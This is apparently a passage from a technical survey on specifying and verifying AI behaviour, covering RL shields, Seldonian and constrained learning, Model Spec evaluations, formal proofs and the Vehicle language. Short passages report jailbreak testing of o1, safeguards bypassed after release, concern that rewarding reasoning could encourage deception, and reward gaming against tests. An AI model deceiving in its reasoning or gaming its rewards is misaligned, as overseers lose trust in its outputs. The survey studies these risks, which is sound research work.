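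Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in a 9-by-9 grid that had to visit coloured regions in a given order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. Only the unshielded robots received penalties for violations. The shielded robots tended to learn faster, partly because they ranked several actions at each step and could learn from every one that the shield rejected. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the same reward. A shield that corrects actions after the agent has chosen them has to stay in place after training, since the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

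The abstraction in this experiment was exact, which is unrealistic for most buildings. In the office robot example, a cautious abstraction might allow people to walk into the conference room at any moment. The shield then has to keep the robot out even when the room is empty, which could make the task impossible if the only way to office 2 is through that room. A more optimistic abstraction might include a light that always comes on three steps before anyone enters. If the robot can leave within three steps, the shield can let it through while the light is off, but this is dangerous if somebody enters without that warning. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent counts as having won the game once the environment departs from the abstraction, so the shield may then allow any action.

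In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about perception. They hold that a shield actually enforces a specification, whereas rewards only encourage compliance, but that the shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about what the agent perceives. For example, a shield meant to keep a robot out of busy rooms will let it in if the camera reports a busy room as empty.

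### Agents that follow new formulas

Most of these methods train one policy for one formula, so a new formula requires new training. DeepLTL trains a single agent that can follow formulas it has never seen. During training, the agent receives random sequences of instructions such as "reach this while avoiding that". It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The sequences become longer and harder as the agent improves.

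For each new formula, software builds the automaton, finds the paths that lead to an accepting state and back to it, and turns each path into a sequence of instructions. For the office task, the sequence would be "reach office 1, then office 2, avoiding the conference room while it is busy", repeated several times. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current position, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate. If a formula allows either of two destinations, the agent can choose the one with the safer route.

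Jackermeier and Abate tested the agent on 16 complex formulas that it could satisfy in finite time. They used three environments: LetterWorld, a small grid of letters; ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot moves among coloured zones; and FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping regions. They compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action, which feeds the structure of the formula into a network, and GCRL-LTL, which combines separately learned skills. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in per cent, over the formulas in each environment.

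| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 41–79 | 82–100 | 97–100 |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 14–93 | 85–89 | 90–98 |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 7–100 | 0–82 | 86–100 |

DeepLTL also completed tasks in fewer steps than GCRL-LTL in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. On one ZoneEnv formula, it averaged 303 steps, compared with 452 for GCRL-LTL. Success rates can't be measured for tasks that never end, such as visiting two zones repeatedly, so the comparison uses the number of completed rounds. On two such tasks in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL averaged 4.16 and 1.71 rounds per episode, while GCRL-LTL averaged 3.14 and 1.31.

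These results are strong for formulas the agent was never trained on, but they are empirical. Each success rate is an average for one formula in one simulator, over 500 episodes for each of five trained agents. When a task never ends, even a high rate can be weak evidence that the agent satisfies the formula. If the office robot had a 98% chance of getting through each round safely, independently of the others, its chance of 100 safe rounds in a row would be about 13%, and its chance of staying safe forever, as the formula requires, would be zero.

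Proving that a policy satisfies the formula again requires a model. If the building has a finite model with known probabilities, a model checker can calculate how likely a fixed policy is to satisfy the whole formula. If only an abstraction is available, a shield can still guarantee that the robot stays out of the busy room, provided the abstraction and the sensors are correct. We would still have to test whether the robot keeps visiting both offices.

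## Learning algorithms that promise a limit on the chance of violation

Tests on randomly drawn cases can put an upper limit on how often a requirement is violated, though no number of tests can prove that a robot will keep visiting both offices forever. Limiting how often violations happen is a weaker requirement than ruling them out, and whether a network meets it depends on how likely each input is. For example, we might allow the network to exceed 0.8 on at most 5% of the inputs it receives, instead of requiring f(x) ≤ 0.8 for every x in [0, 1].

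With weights (1, 0), the two-weight network f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs x, so it breaks the ceiling 20% of the time if x is uniform on [0, 1]. Someone who doesn't know this can draw random inputs and run the network on them. If the true violation rate were 5% or more, the chance that 59 independent draws all satisfied the ceiling would be at most

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

If 59 draws produce no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 5%. The network with weights (1, 0) would pass this test only about twice in a million attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below r takes roughly 3/r draws without a violation, however large the network is.

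The conclusion applies only to the distribution the test inputs were drawn from. The training data in this example stop at 0.75, and (1, 0) never breaks the ceiling on that range. If the test inputs also come from [0, 0.75], all 59 will pass, and the violation rate on that range is indeed below 5%. But if the network later receives inputs from all of [0, 1], the rate is 20%, and if it receives only inputs above 0.8, the rate is 100%, and no number of test inputs from [0, 0.75] would reveal these violations.

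### Return a model or refuse

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a test of this kind into the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g(θ) ≤ 0 means that model θ is acceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. An algorithm a that learns from a dataset D must then satisfy

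Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the ceiling, g(θ) would be the violation rate minus 0.05. The probability is over the random dataset, because a particular model is either acceptable or not. If many people each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, we would expect at most a fraction δ of them to get an unacceptable model.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data. Thomas and colleagues used 20% to choose a model and kept 80% for the test.
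2. On the first part, find a candidate that fits well and seems likely to pass the test. Their regression algorithm doubles the test's margin of error at this stage, so that fewer candidates narrowly fail later.
3. On the second part, compute an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at most 0, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen for doing well on some data will usually do better on that data than on other data. Refusing to return a candidate is sensible when there is something to fall back on, such as a doctor's current prescription. An algorithm that always refused would also stay within the limit on the chance of violation, so its refusal rate matters too.

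How much data the test needs depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality works for any quantity with known limits, but it is conservative, so the ceiling would need 600 clean draws instead of 59. Student's t-test needs less data but assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it "quasi-Seldonian". In a simulated hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 examples to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

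The t-test can fail badly when violations are rare. Its margin of error is proportional to the spread of the sample, and ten draws without a violation have no spread, so the margin is zero and the model passes. The network with weights (1, 0) would produce ten such draws about 11% of the time, more than twice the permitted 5%.

### Grades and insulin doses

In their first experiment, Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance exam scores to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students in their first three semesters at university. They required the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28. Quasi-Seldonian linear regression reduced the gap to 0.03, with a slightly larger overall error.

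An ordinary penalty for unfairness also brought the gap down to 0.04, but the gap was 0.26 when the coefficient was ten times smaller. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user only has to state the largest acceptable gap, rather than find the right penalty coefficient.

This experiment doesn't show how often the algorithm fails, because each model was trained on all the students but one, so the models were nearly identical. A second experiment gives better evidence. It used 250 random training sets of each size to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian classifiers broke the requirement in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one definition, though they were not designed for all five. With little data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned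 no classifier or a less accurate one.

The third experiment adjusted insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing rule had to avoid increasing low blood sugar compared with the initial rule. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never returned a rule that increased it, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety test often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The promise is relative to the initial rule, so if that rule is dangerous, the new one may be just as dangerous.

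### What the 95% refers to

Because refusals count as successes, 1 − δ is not the probability that a returned model is acceptable. Suppose every candidate breaks the ceiling on 6% of inputs. About 2.6% of them will pass the 59-draw test by chance, so the guarantee holds even though every returned model is unacceptable.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an engineer retrains after every refusal and tests each new candidate on 59 fresh draws. If 20 candidates all have violation rates just above 5%, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The engineer would have to divide δ among the attempts to keep the original guarantee. Loops of training and verification don't have this problem, because a sound proof is valid regardless of how many attempts came before it.

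*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out another limit, that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained. One could still run the held-out test on such a model, but a failed test wouldn't make the model safer.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Constrained learning puts the requirement into the optimisation problem itself. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, minimise the average loss on the data subject to limits on other losses. A limit can apply to an average or to almost every input. Each has a multiplier μ, which acts as a penalty coefficient that changes during training. The algorithm trains the network with the current multipliers, then updates each one:

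μ ← max( 0, μ + η · (constraint loss − limit) ).

The multiplier rises while the network exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes.

For the two-weight network, the data loss is the total squared error on the four examples, and the constraint is f(1) ≤ 0.8. For a given μ, the best weights are w = 1 + 0.8μ and a = 6.4μ, which give f(1) = 1 − 2.4μ. Starting from μ = 0 with η = 0.2, the first update raises μ to 0.04 and lowers f(1) from 1 to 0.904. The second lowers f(1) to about 0.854. The process settles at μ = 1/12, where the weights are (16/15, 8/15), the best that satisfy the constraint. A fixed coefficient of 0.04 would have left f(1) at 0.904.

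The final multiplier also measures what the requirement costs. Here, raising the ceiling by 0.01 would reduce the squared error by about 0.0008.

In one experiment, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without constraints, about 8% of its predictions on test data would have changed if the person's gender had been reversed. With a constraint at every training example, fewer than 1% would have. The people with the largest multipliers, for whom the constraint was hardest to satisfy, were more often non-white, born outside the US or married.

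Their main theorem concerns the best multipliers and weights for the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting network exceeds each average limit by at most ε on new data, and satisfies each limit on individual inputs except on a set of probability at most ε. Its average data loss is also close to the best possible. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The losses are bounded, change at a limited rate and are convex as functions of the network's output (they needn't be convex in the weights).
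- The networks can closely approximate every function in a larger, convex class.
- Some network satisfies all the constraints with room to spare.
- The number of samples is at least proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of networks is.

Another theorem about the algorithm assumes that each round of training comes close to the global minimum, which nobody can normally check for a neural network. It also bounds only the combined objective, not the violation. In the experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data instead of waiting for training to converge, which the theorem doesn't cover.

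Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) proved a similar result in *AL-CoLe* for an augmented Lagrangian, which uses a quadratic penalty as well as multipliers. The solution exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error, but this error has to be small for every possible setting of the weights at once. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* notes that guarantees based on VC dimension are typically vacuous for modern networks, which have far more weights than training examples. The held-out test avoids this difficulty because it checks only one finished model.

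### Multipliers and a safety test together

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combined the two approaches for language models. They used human judgements to train one network to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness. They then trained the language model to be helpful, using a multiplier to keep the average harm score below a limit, with a margin for sampling error. They returned the model only if it passed a t-test on held-out prompts.

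In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, the same reasoning as for the 59 draws would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the promised limit of 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent.

A limit on average harm gives weak protection against the worst answers. If 999 answers score −5 and one scores +1,000, the average is about −4, which satisfies a limit of 0. The scores also come from a trained network, which may misjudge an answer. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the distribution of prompts stays the same, and that it can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

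### When a limit on the average is enough

For some requirements, a statistical guarantee works better than a worst-case proof. Equal average errors for men and women is a property of a population, so a verifier can't check it by searching a box of inputs. The held-out test also works when people can recognise a bad outcome but can't define it in a formula. For example, they can judge a stop-sign detector's answers on randomly chosen photographs. The test only requires running the network, so it is practical for models far too large for a complete verifier.

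A limit on the chance of violation is a poor substitute for a proof when a single failure would be catastrophic. Showing that a violation happens less than once in a million cases takes about three million samples without one. The near-collisions that Bak and Tran found were so rare in random simulations that the ACAS Xu prototype would have passed a test on 59 encounters more than 99.9% of the time. Passing would have supported the true conclusion that fewer than 5% of encounters end in a near-collision, but that limit is too weak to justify letting an aircraft fly.

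Attackers are a problem for a different reason. They choose their inputs, and the MNIST results of Flinkow and colleagues showed that a network can meet a requirement at most random points and still fail at nearly every point an attack finds. We can therefore infer almost nothing about attacks from a low failure rate on random inputs.

The 2025 workshop report *Science of Safe AI* asks how a specification language could include both absolute and statistical definitions of safety. Certified accuracy already combines the two, because each proof is absolute but the share of test images with a proof is only an estimate of the share among new images from the same source.

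### Using a verifier to bound what training could have done

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* applies a verifier to the training process to bound the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The gap is small on average if training is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's losses. For example, if training consisted only of averaging 100 numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one number would change the result by at most 0.01.

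For neural networks, mathematical formulas for stability usually give useless bounds or require assumptions that the networks don't meet. The new method computes stability instead. It runs training with an interval for every weight, wide enough to contain the result of replacing any k examples with any others. IBP then bounds how much the loss could vary within those intervals. Let U_k be the resulting bound on the effect of one more replacement after k others, and let B be the largest value of U_k · e^(−βk) for k from 0 to n, the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

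expected gap ≤ B · exp( β·√(n/2 · log(1/δ)) + nβ²/8 ).

The verifier supplies B, and the exponential factor accounts for using only one random dataset. With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, this factor is about 3.9 for any n. Bounding B doesn't require a separate training run for every k, because intervals computed for many replacements also cover smaller numbers of replacements.

The researchers tested the method on a toy problem, small image classifiers, and final layers added to language models to detect hate speech. Its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound methods. One popular numerical estimate was even tighter on the toy problem, but it repeatedly fell below the true gap.

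The intervals widen as networks get deeper or train for longer, which can make the bound useless. The bound also limits only the average gap over possible training sets, and the version for one trained model is considerably looser. The loss in the theorem could measure violations of a specification, such as how far f(x) exceeds 0.8, but the experiments covered only classification losses.

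## Language models: written rules for behaviour and machine-checked outputs

Developers train language models to satisfy two kinds of specification. The first is a prose document that describes how the model should behave, and another language model usually judges whether a reply complies with it. The second is a formal statement about a program or proof that the model writes, and a proof checker determines whether the statement holds.

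### Rules in prose

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, and the higher level takes precedence when two conflict. For example, if a user asks the model to make fun of them, it should comply, because the request outranks a default against abuse. The model should still refuse to help a user make a bomb, because no user can override that prohibition.

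OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed rules on style (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

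Much of the document fits the form "P implies Q". In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) extracted 405 rules from an earlier version, each with a precondition and a postcondition. They left both in ordinary English because translating them into logic tends to lose defaults, exceptions and the differences between "must", "should" and "may".

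Xie and colleagues call two rules of equal authority inconsistent if some situation meets both preconditions but no reply can satisfy both postconditions. For example, one rule forbids the model from making changes to a text that the user didn't request, and another requires code to run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in return. The model must either make an unrequested change or return broken code, so training could not make it satisfy both rules. Xie and colleagues used a language model to search for such conflicts. It reported 13, but they confirmed only five when they checked by hand, and it may have missed others.

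### How the rules enter training

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, described how OpenAI trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The specification consisted of policies on topics such as self-harm and illicit behaviour, and drew partly on the Model Spec. The method has four steps:

1. Give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant policy, and tell it to cite the policy while working out its answer.
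2. Have a judge model, which also receives the policy, score each answer several times. Use the lowest score, because a single run may overlook a problem, and discard answers that score badly.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. The model thus learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the judge's score as a reward. The judge no longer sees the reasoning, because rewarding it directly might encourage deceptive reasoning.

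OpenAI used the first three steps for all its o-series models and added the judge's reward for o1 and o3-mini. To test o1, Guan and colleagues took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each with 35 known jailbreak techniques. They scored safety using only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. o1 scored 0.88, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37. Human reviewers confirmed the pattern. o1 also refused fewer harmless requests.

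In experiments with a smaller model, both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning contributed to the improvement. Putting summaries of all the policies in the prompt, without safety training, worked less well. Some of what the model learned carried over to new kinds of attack. A version whose safety training contained only plain English resisted every encoded attack on 97% of forbidden requests, compared with 65% without safety training. But it resisted attacks in other languages only 69% of the time, compared with 44% without safety training. All these tests use known attacks, so, like PGD, they can miss a worse one.

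### What a compliance rate measures

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested models' compliance with the whole text-only part of the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 of its clauses. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user then asks for three. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what counts as compliance. It scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is at least 6. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

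Guo and Wolfe chose prompts to cover the document instead of drawing them at random from real use, so these rates don't estimate how often users encounter a violation. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously for this reason, and note that the prompts are simple everyday requests, not attacks. GPT-5 Thinking, which came first, graded its own replies. The researchers checked the grading notes against human labels, but this doesn't rule out that the model favoured its own way of answering.

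The choice of grader can change a model's score considerably. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) scored the same stored replies with three graders from different companies. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but a single model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as grader, GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that apply to it in the Model Spec. This is a much worse result than Guo and Wolfe's 72% compliance, but the tests also differ. Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with four prompts, the last one adversarial, and their figure covers only hard constraints.

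Part of the disagreement comes from the documents themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models grade 5,000 replies by OpenAI models to requests that set two values against each other. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Agreement among the graders, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 passed the reply because it contained nothing false, but Claude failed it because it omitted well-established theories.

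Zhang and colleagues also found that all five OpenAI models broke the Spec together in 9.7% of the scenarios where their replies differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. They take this as a sign of flaws in the Spec. Xie and colleagues object that the models may differ because of their training or abilities, and that a real contradiction can go unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way.

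Anyone can check an ACAS Xu counterexample by running the network, but people or graders may disagree about whether a language model's reply breaks a rule. Compliance is empirical satisfaction in a weaker sense than before, because the tests cover few inputs and a second network, which makes its own errors, judges each result. Training has the same problem, since it rewards replies that the judge scores highly, whether or not they comply.

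OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every situation and may generalise in unintended ways. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that developers should publish their methods for making models follow such documents and how well those methods work.

### Programs and proofs that a checker accepts

In languages such as Lean and Dafny, one can state exactly what a program must do and have software check a proof that it does. The specification has a familiar form:

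for all x, pre(x) implies post(x, g(x)).

Here g is a program that the language model wrote, and x ranges over the inputs to that program, not over prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model can receive a reward of 1 if the checker accepts its proof and 0 otherwise. David Dalrymple, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), notes that this reward is much harder to game than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder of research.)

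An accepted proof guarantees that g meets its specification on every permitted input. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which may still write a faulty program for the next task, so each new program needs its own check. Similarly, the proofs in *Spec2Weights* covered the small networks that Claude wrote, not Claude itself.

A weak specification can also let a useless program through. The two-weight network with weights (0, 0) always outputs zero, so it satisfies the ceiling of 0.8. The training data ruled out this solution earlier, but training with a reward based only on the checker uses no such data. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

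In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write better specifications in Lean. Their system splits a task description into separate requirements, creates tests for each, and has a language model draft a specification. Suppose the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. A draft without that rule might accept 2 for the list [1, 2] when the correct answer is 1. Lean can prove that the draft accepts the wrong answer. The system then traces the failed test to the requirement about ties and has the model rewrite only that part of the draft. If Lean can't settle a test, a language model judges it.

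They ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a collection of programming problems, turned the records into 343,827 training examples, and fine-tuned two Qwen models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the models' scores on the Verina benchmark by 15.6 to 18.2 points for writing specifications and by 18.2 to 21.5 points for writing code. The specification scores rose by 62% to 106% in relative terms, but these figures imply that both models still scored below 50% on that task. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 86.6% using the system without extra training. The fine-tuned models learned by imitating examples, so Lean helped produce the training data but didn't supply a reward. Other developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write formal proofs, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025.

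### Guarantees about effects on the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a more ambitious use of formal verification. They want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, and this takes three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
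- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The Lyapunov-stable controllers already had these components on a small scale, with the equations of motion as the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, not to their consequences. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough confidence for dangerous systems. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

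The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model and safety specification for open-ended settings. A few equations describe a pendulum, but a world model for an assistant that advises millions of people would have to predict what they do with the advice. The specification would have to define harm. If either leaves out something important, a system can have a valid safety proof and still cause harm.

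Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but reply that theoretical definitions exist, that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular context, and that a guarantee could use several specifications or a probability distribution over them, perhaps learned. The world model can also be conservative and allow for more outcomes than would really occur. This answer is convincing for a bounded system such as a power grid, but less so for a general assistant, because a learned specification can be wrong in the same ways as any other trained model. A very conservative world model could also rule out almost every useful action, as a very conservative shield can.

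### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding, set out to show that such guarantees are practical. Dalrymple was its director at first. In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it planned a single award of £18 million to a non-profit organisation. The winner would build a "gatekeeper" to control the risks of other AI systems, with four technical objectives:

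- turn human knowledge into formal world models that people can audit
- draw reliable conclusions from those models efficiently
- check proposed actions, and reject any whose estimated chance of violating the specification is too high
- train control policies, with a safer backup policy for when a check fails.

The aim was to challenge the claim that provably safe systems would be uncompetitive even if someone could specify real-world safety. Applicants also had to show that they could govern and secure the technology, since others might misuse it.

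ARIA stopped the selection before making the award. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that AI had progressed faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities would probably soon exist without a dedicated team. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

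The £18 million went to tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software and other designs, with cybersecurity as the first application. One of Dalrymple's examples is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The programme also funds mathematical theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists a project on quantitative logic co-led by Robert Atkey, one of the researchers behind QLL.

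The change makes the problem of open-ended settings easier, since software is much simpler to model than human behaviour, although ARIA didn't present it as a response to the objection about such settings. But Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit.

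## Vehicle: one specification for training, verification and system proof

Auditing a specification helps only if the training code, the verifier and the proof about the larger system all use that same specification. Engineers usually write the requirement separately for each tool and judge informally whether the versions agree. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language for writing it once. The Vehicle compiler translates the specification into a loss function for training, queries for a verifier and a statement for a proof assistant. Vehicle is the most direct attempt so far to join training, verification and system proof.

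### A car in a crosswind

The example is a self-driving car that must never leave a straight road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25 metres, and the crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A neural network receives the current sensor reading s₂ and the previous reading s₁, and returns a change c in the sideways velocity.

A verifier that examines only the network can't check this, because it depends on how the car moves. But it follows from a requirement on single runs of the network. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

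−1.25 < c + 2s₂ − s₁ < 1.25.

To see why, let p₁ and p₂ be the car's true positions at the two readings. The car would repeat its last movement, p₂ − p₁, if neither c nor the wind changed anything, so its next position is

p₃ = 2p₂ − p₁ + c + (change in wind).

With a perfect sensor and c = s₁ − 2s₂, only the change in wind would move the car off centre. The sensor errors add at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, the deviation the requirement allows adds less than 1.25, and the change in wind adds at most 1. The car therefore ends up less than 3 metres from the centre. Its next reading is within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at every later step.

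With the type declarations shortened, the requirement looks like this in Vehicle:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

@property
safe = forall x . (forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25) =>
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - (x ! 1) < 1.25
```

Here `x ! 0` is the current reading and `x ! 1` is the previous one, both in metres. `normalise` converts them to the 0-to-1 scale the network uses.

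### Three translations of one text

For training, the compiler separates the range of x from the condition on the output and uses a differentiable logic to turn the condition into a loss. With DL2, the loss at one pair of readings is max(|c + 2s₂ − s₁| − 1.25, 0). If the current reading is 2, the previous one is 0 and the network returns 0, the loss is 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. The user adds this loss to the ordinary data loss in PyTorch or TensorFlow. According to Vehicle's tutorial chapter *Property-Driven Training*, users can choose how to search for bad inputs. The default is based on the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD.

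For verification, the compiler rewrites everything in terms of the numbers that enter and leave the network. If a and b are the normalised readings, then s₂ = 8a − 4 and s₁ = 8b − 4. The condition can fail in two directions, so the verifier Marabou receives two queries. Both restrict a and b to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. One asks for a violation with

c + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25,

and the other for a violation with c + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75. If neither has a solution, the network meets the specification. If Marabou finds one with a = 0.75, Vehicle converts it back to a reading of 2 metres.

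For the system proof, the compiler translates the same requirement into a theorem in the proof assistant Agda. The theorem represents the network as a function without a definition. In place of a proof, it has a call to Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's stored result. Vehicle also compares the network file's hash with the one it recorded during verification. If someone has retrained the network since then, the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

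*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extended the export to three more proof assistants, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't yet have the connection to stored results, so neither automatically detects a retrained network. The paper keeps the network itself outside the proof assistant because PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three operators and were already slow.

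### The embedding gap

The specification is in metres because the engineers who have to check it think in metres. Marabou's queries contain only unitless numbers, and few people would recognise that c + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25 is about a road. Vehicle's developers use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about these two descriptions.

Cordeiro and colleagues split the complete proof into three lemmas. Let e be the function that converts real quantities into the network's inputs, f the network, u the function that converts its outputs back, and s(·) the rest of the program. The lemmas are

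1. Ξ(f): the network has property Ξ.
2. For every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e): any network with property Ξ gives a solution with property Φ once the conversions are included.
3. For every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)): any solution with property Φ makes the whole program satisfy Ψ.

For the car, Ξ is the claim that neither Marabou query has a solution, Φ is the requirement in metres, and Ψ is the claim that the car never leaves the road. Marabou proves the first lemma, the compiler is responsible for the second, and a person proves the third in a proof assistant, using the argument about p₃.

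Some conversions are harder than dividing by 8. For example, the network may receive a "no" or "yes" input as 0 or 1. Stating exactly that only these two values are possible requires an "or" for every such input, which makes verification much slower. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people usually allow every value from 0 to 1 instead. A proof for the whole range is still valid, but the verifier may reject a good network because of its behaviour at a value like 0.3, which represents neither "no" nor "yes".

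The second lemma is only as reliable as the compiler. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations to loss functions and verifier queries are sound and, in a general sense, equivalent. For the export to proof assistants, the 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper proof that assumes the type-checker and some other parts of the compiler are correct. Anyone who relies on the final theorem therefore has to trust Vehicle as well as the proof assistant.

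### Boxes and logics together

Vehicle's training code needs a general recipe for turning "P implies Q" into a training objective. One such recipe, published by Flinkow and colleagues in 2025, combines a search over the inputs that satisfy P with a logical loss for Q. They build the search region from the parts of P. A limit on one input gives a box unrestricted in every other direction, "and" intersects two regions, "or" takes their union, and "not" takes the complement. Their software stores only a lower and an upper limit for each input, so it works directly with single boxes.

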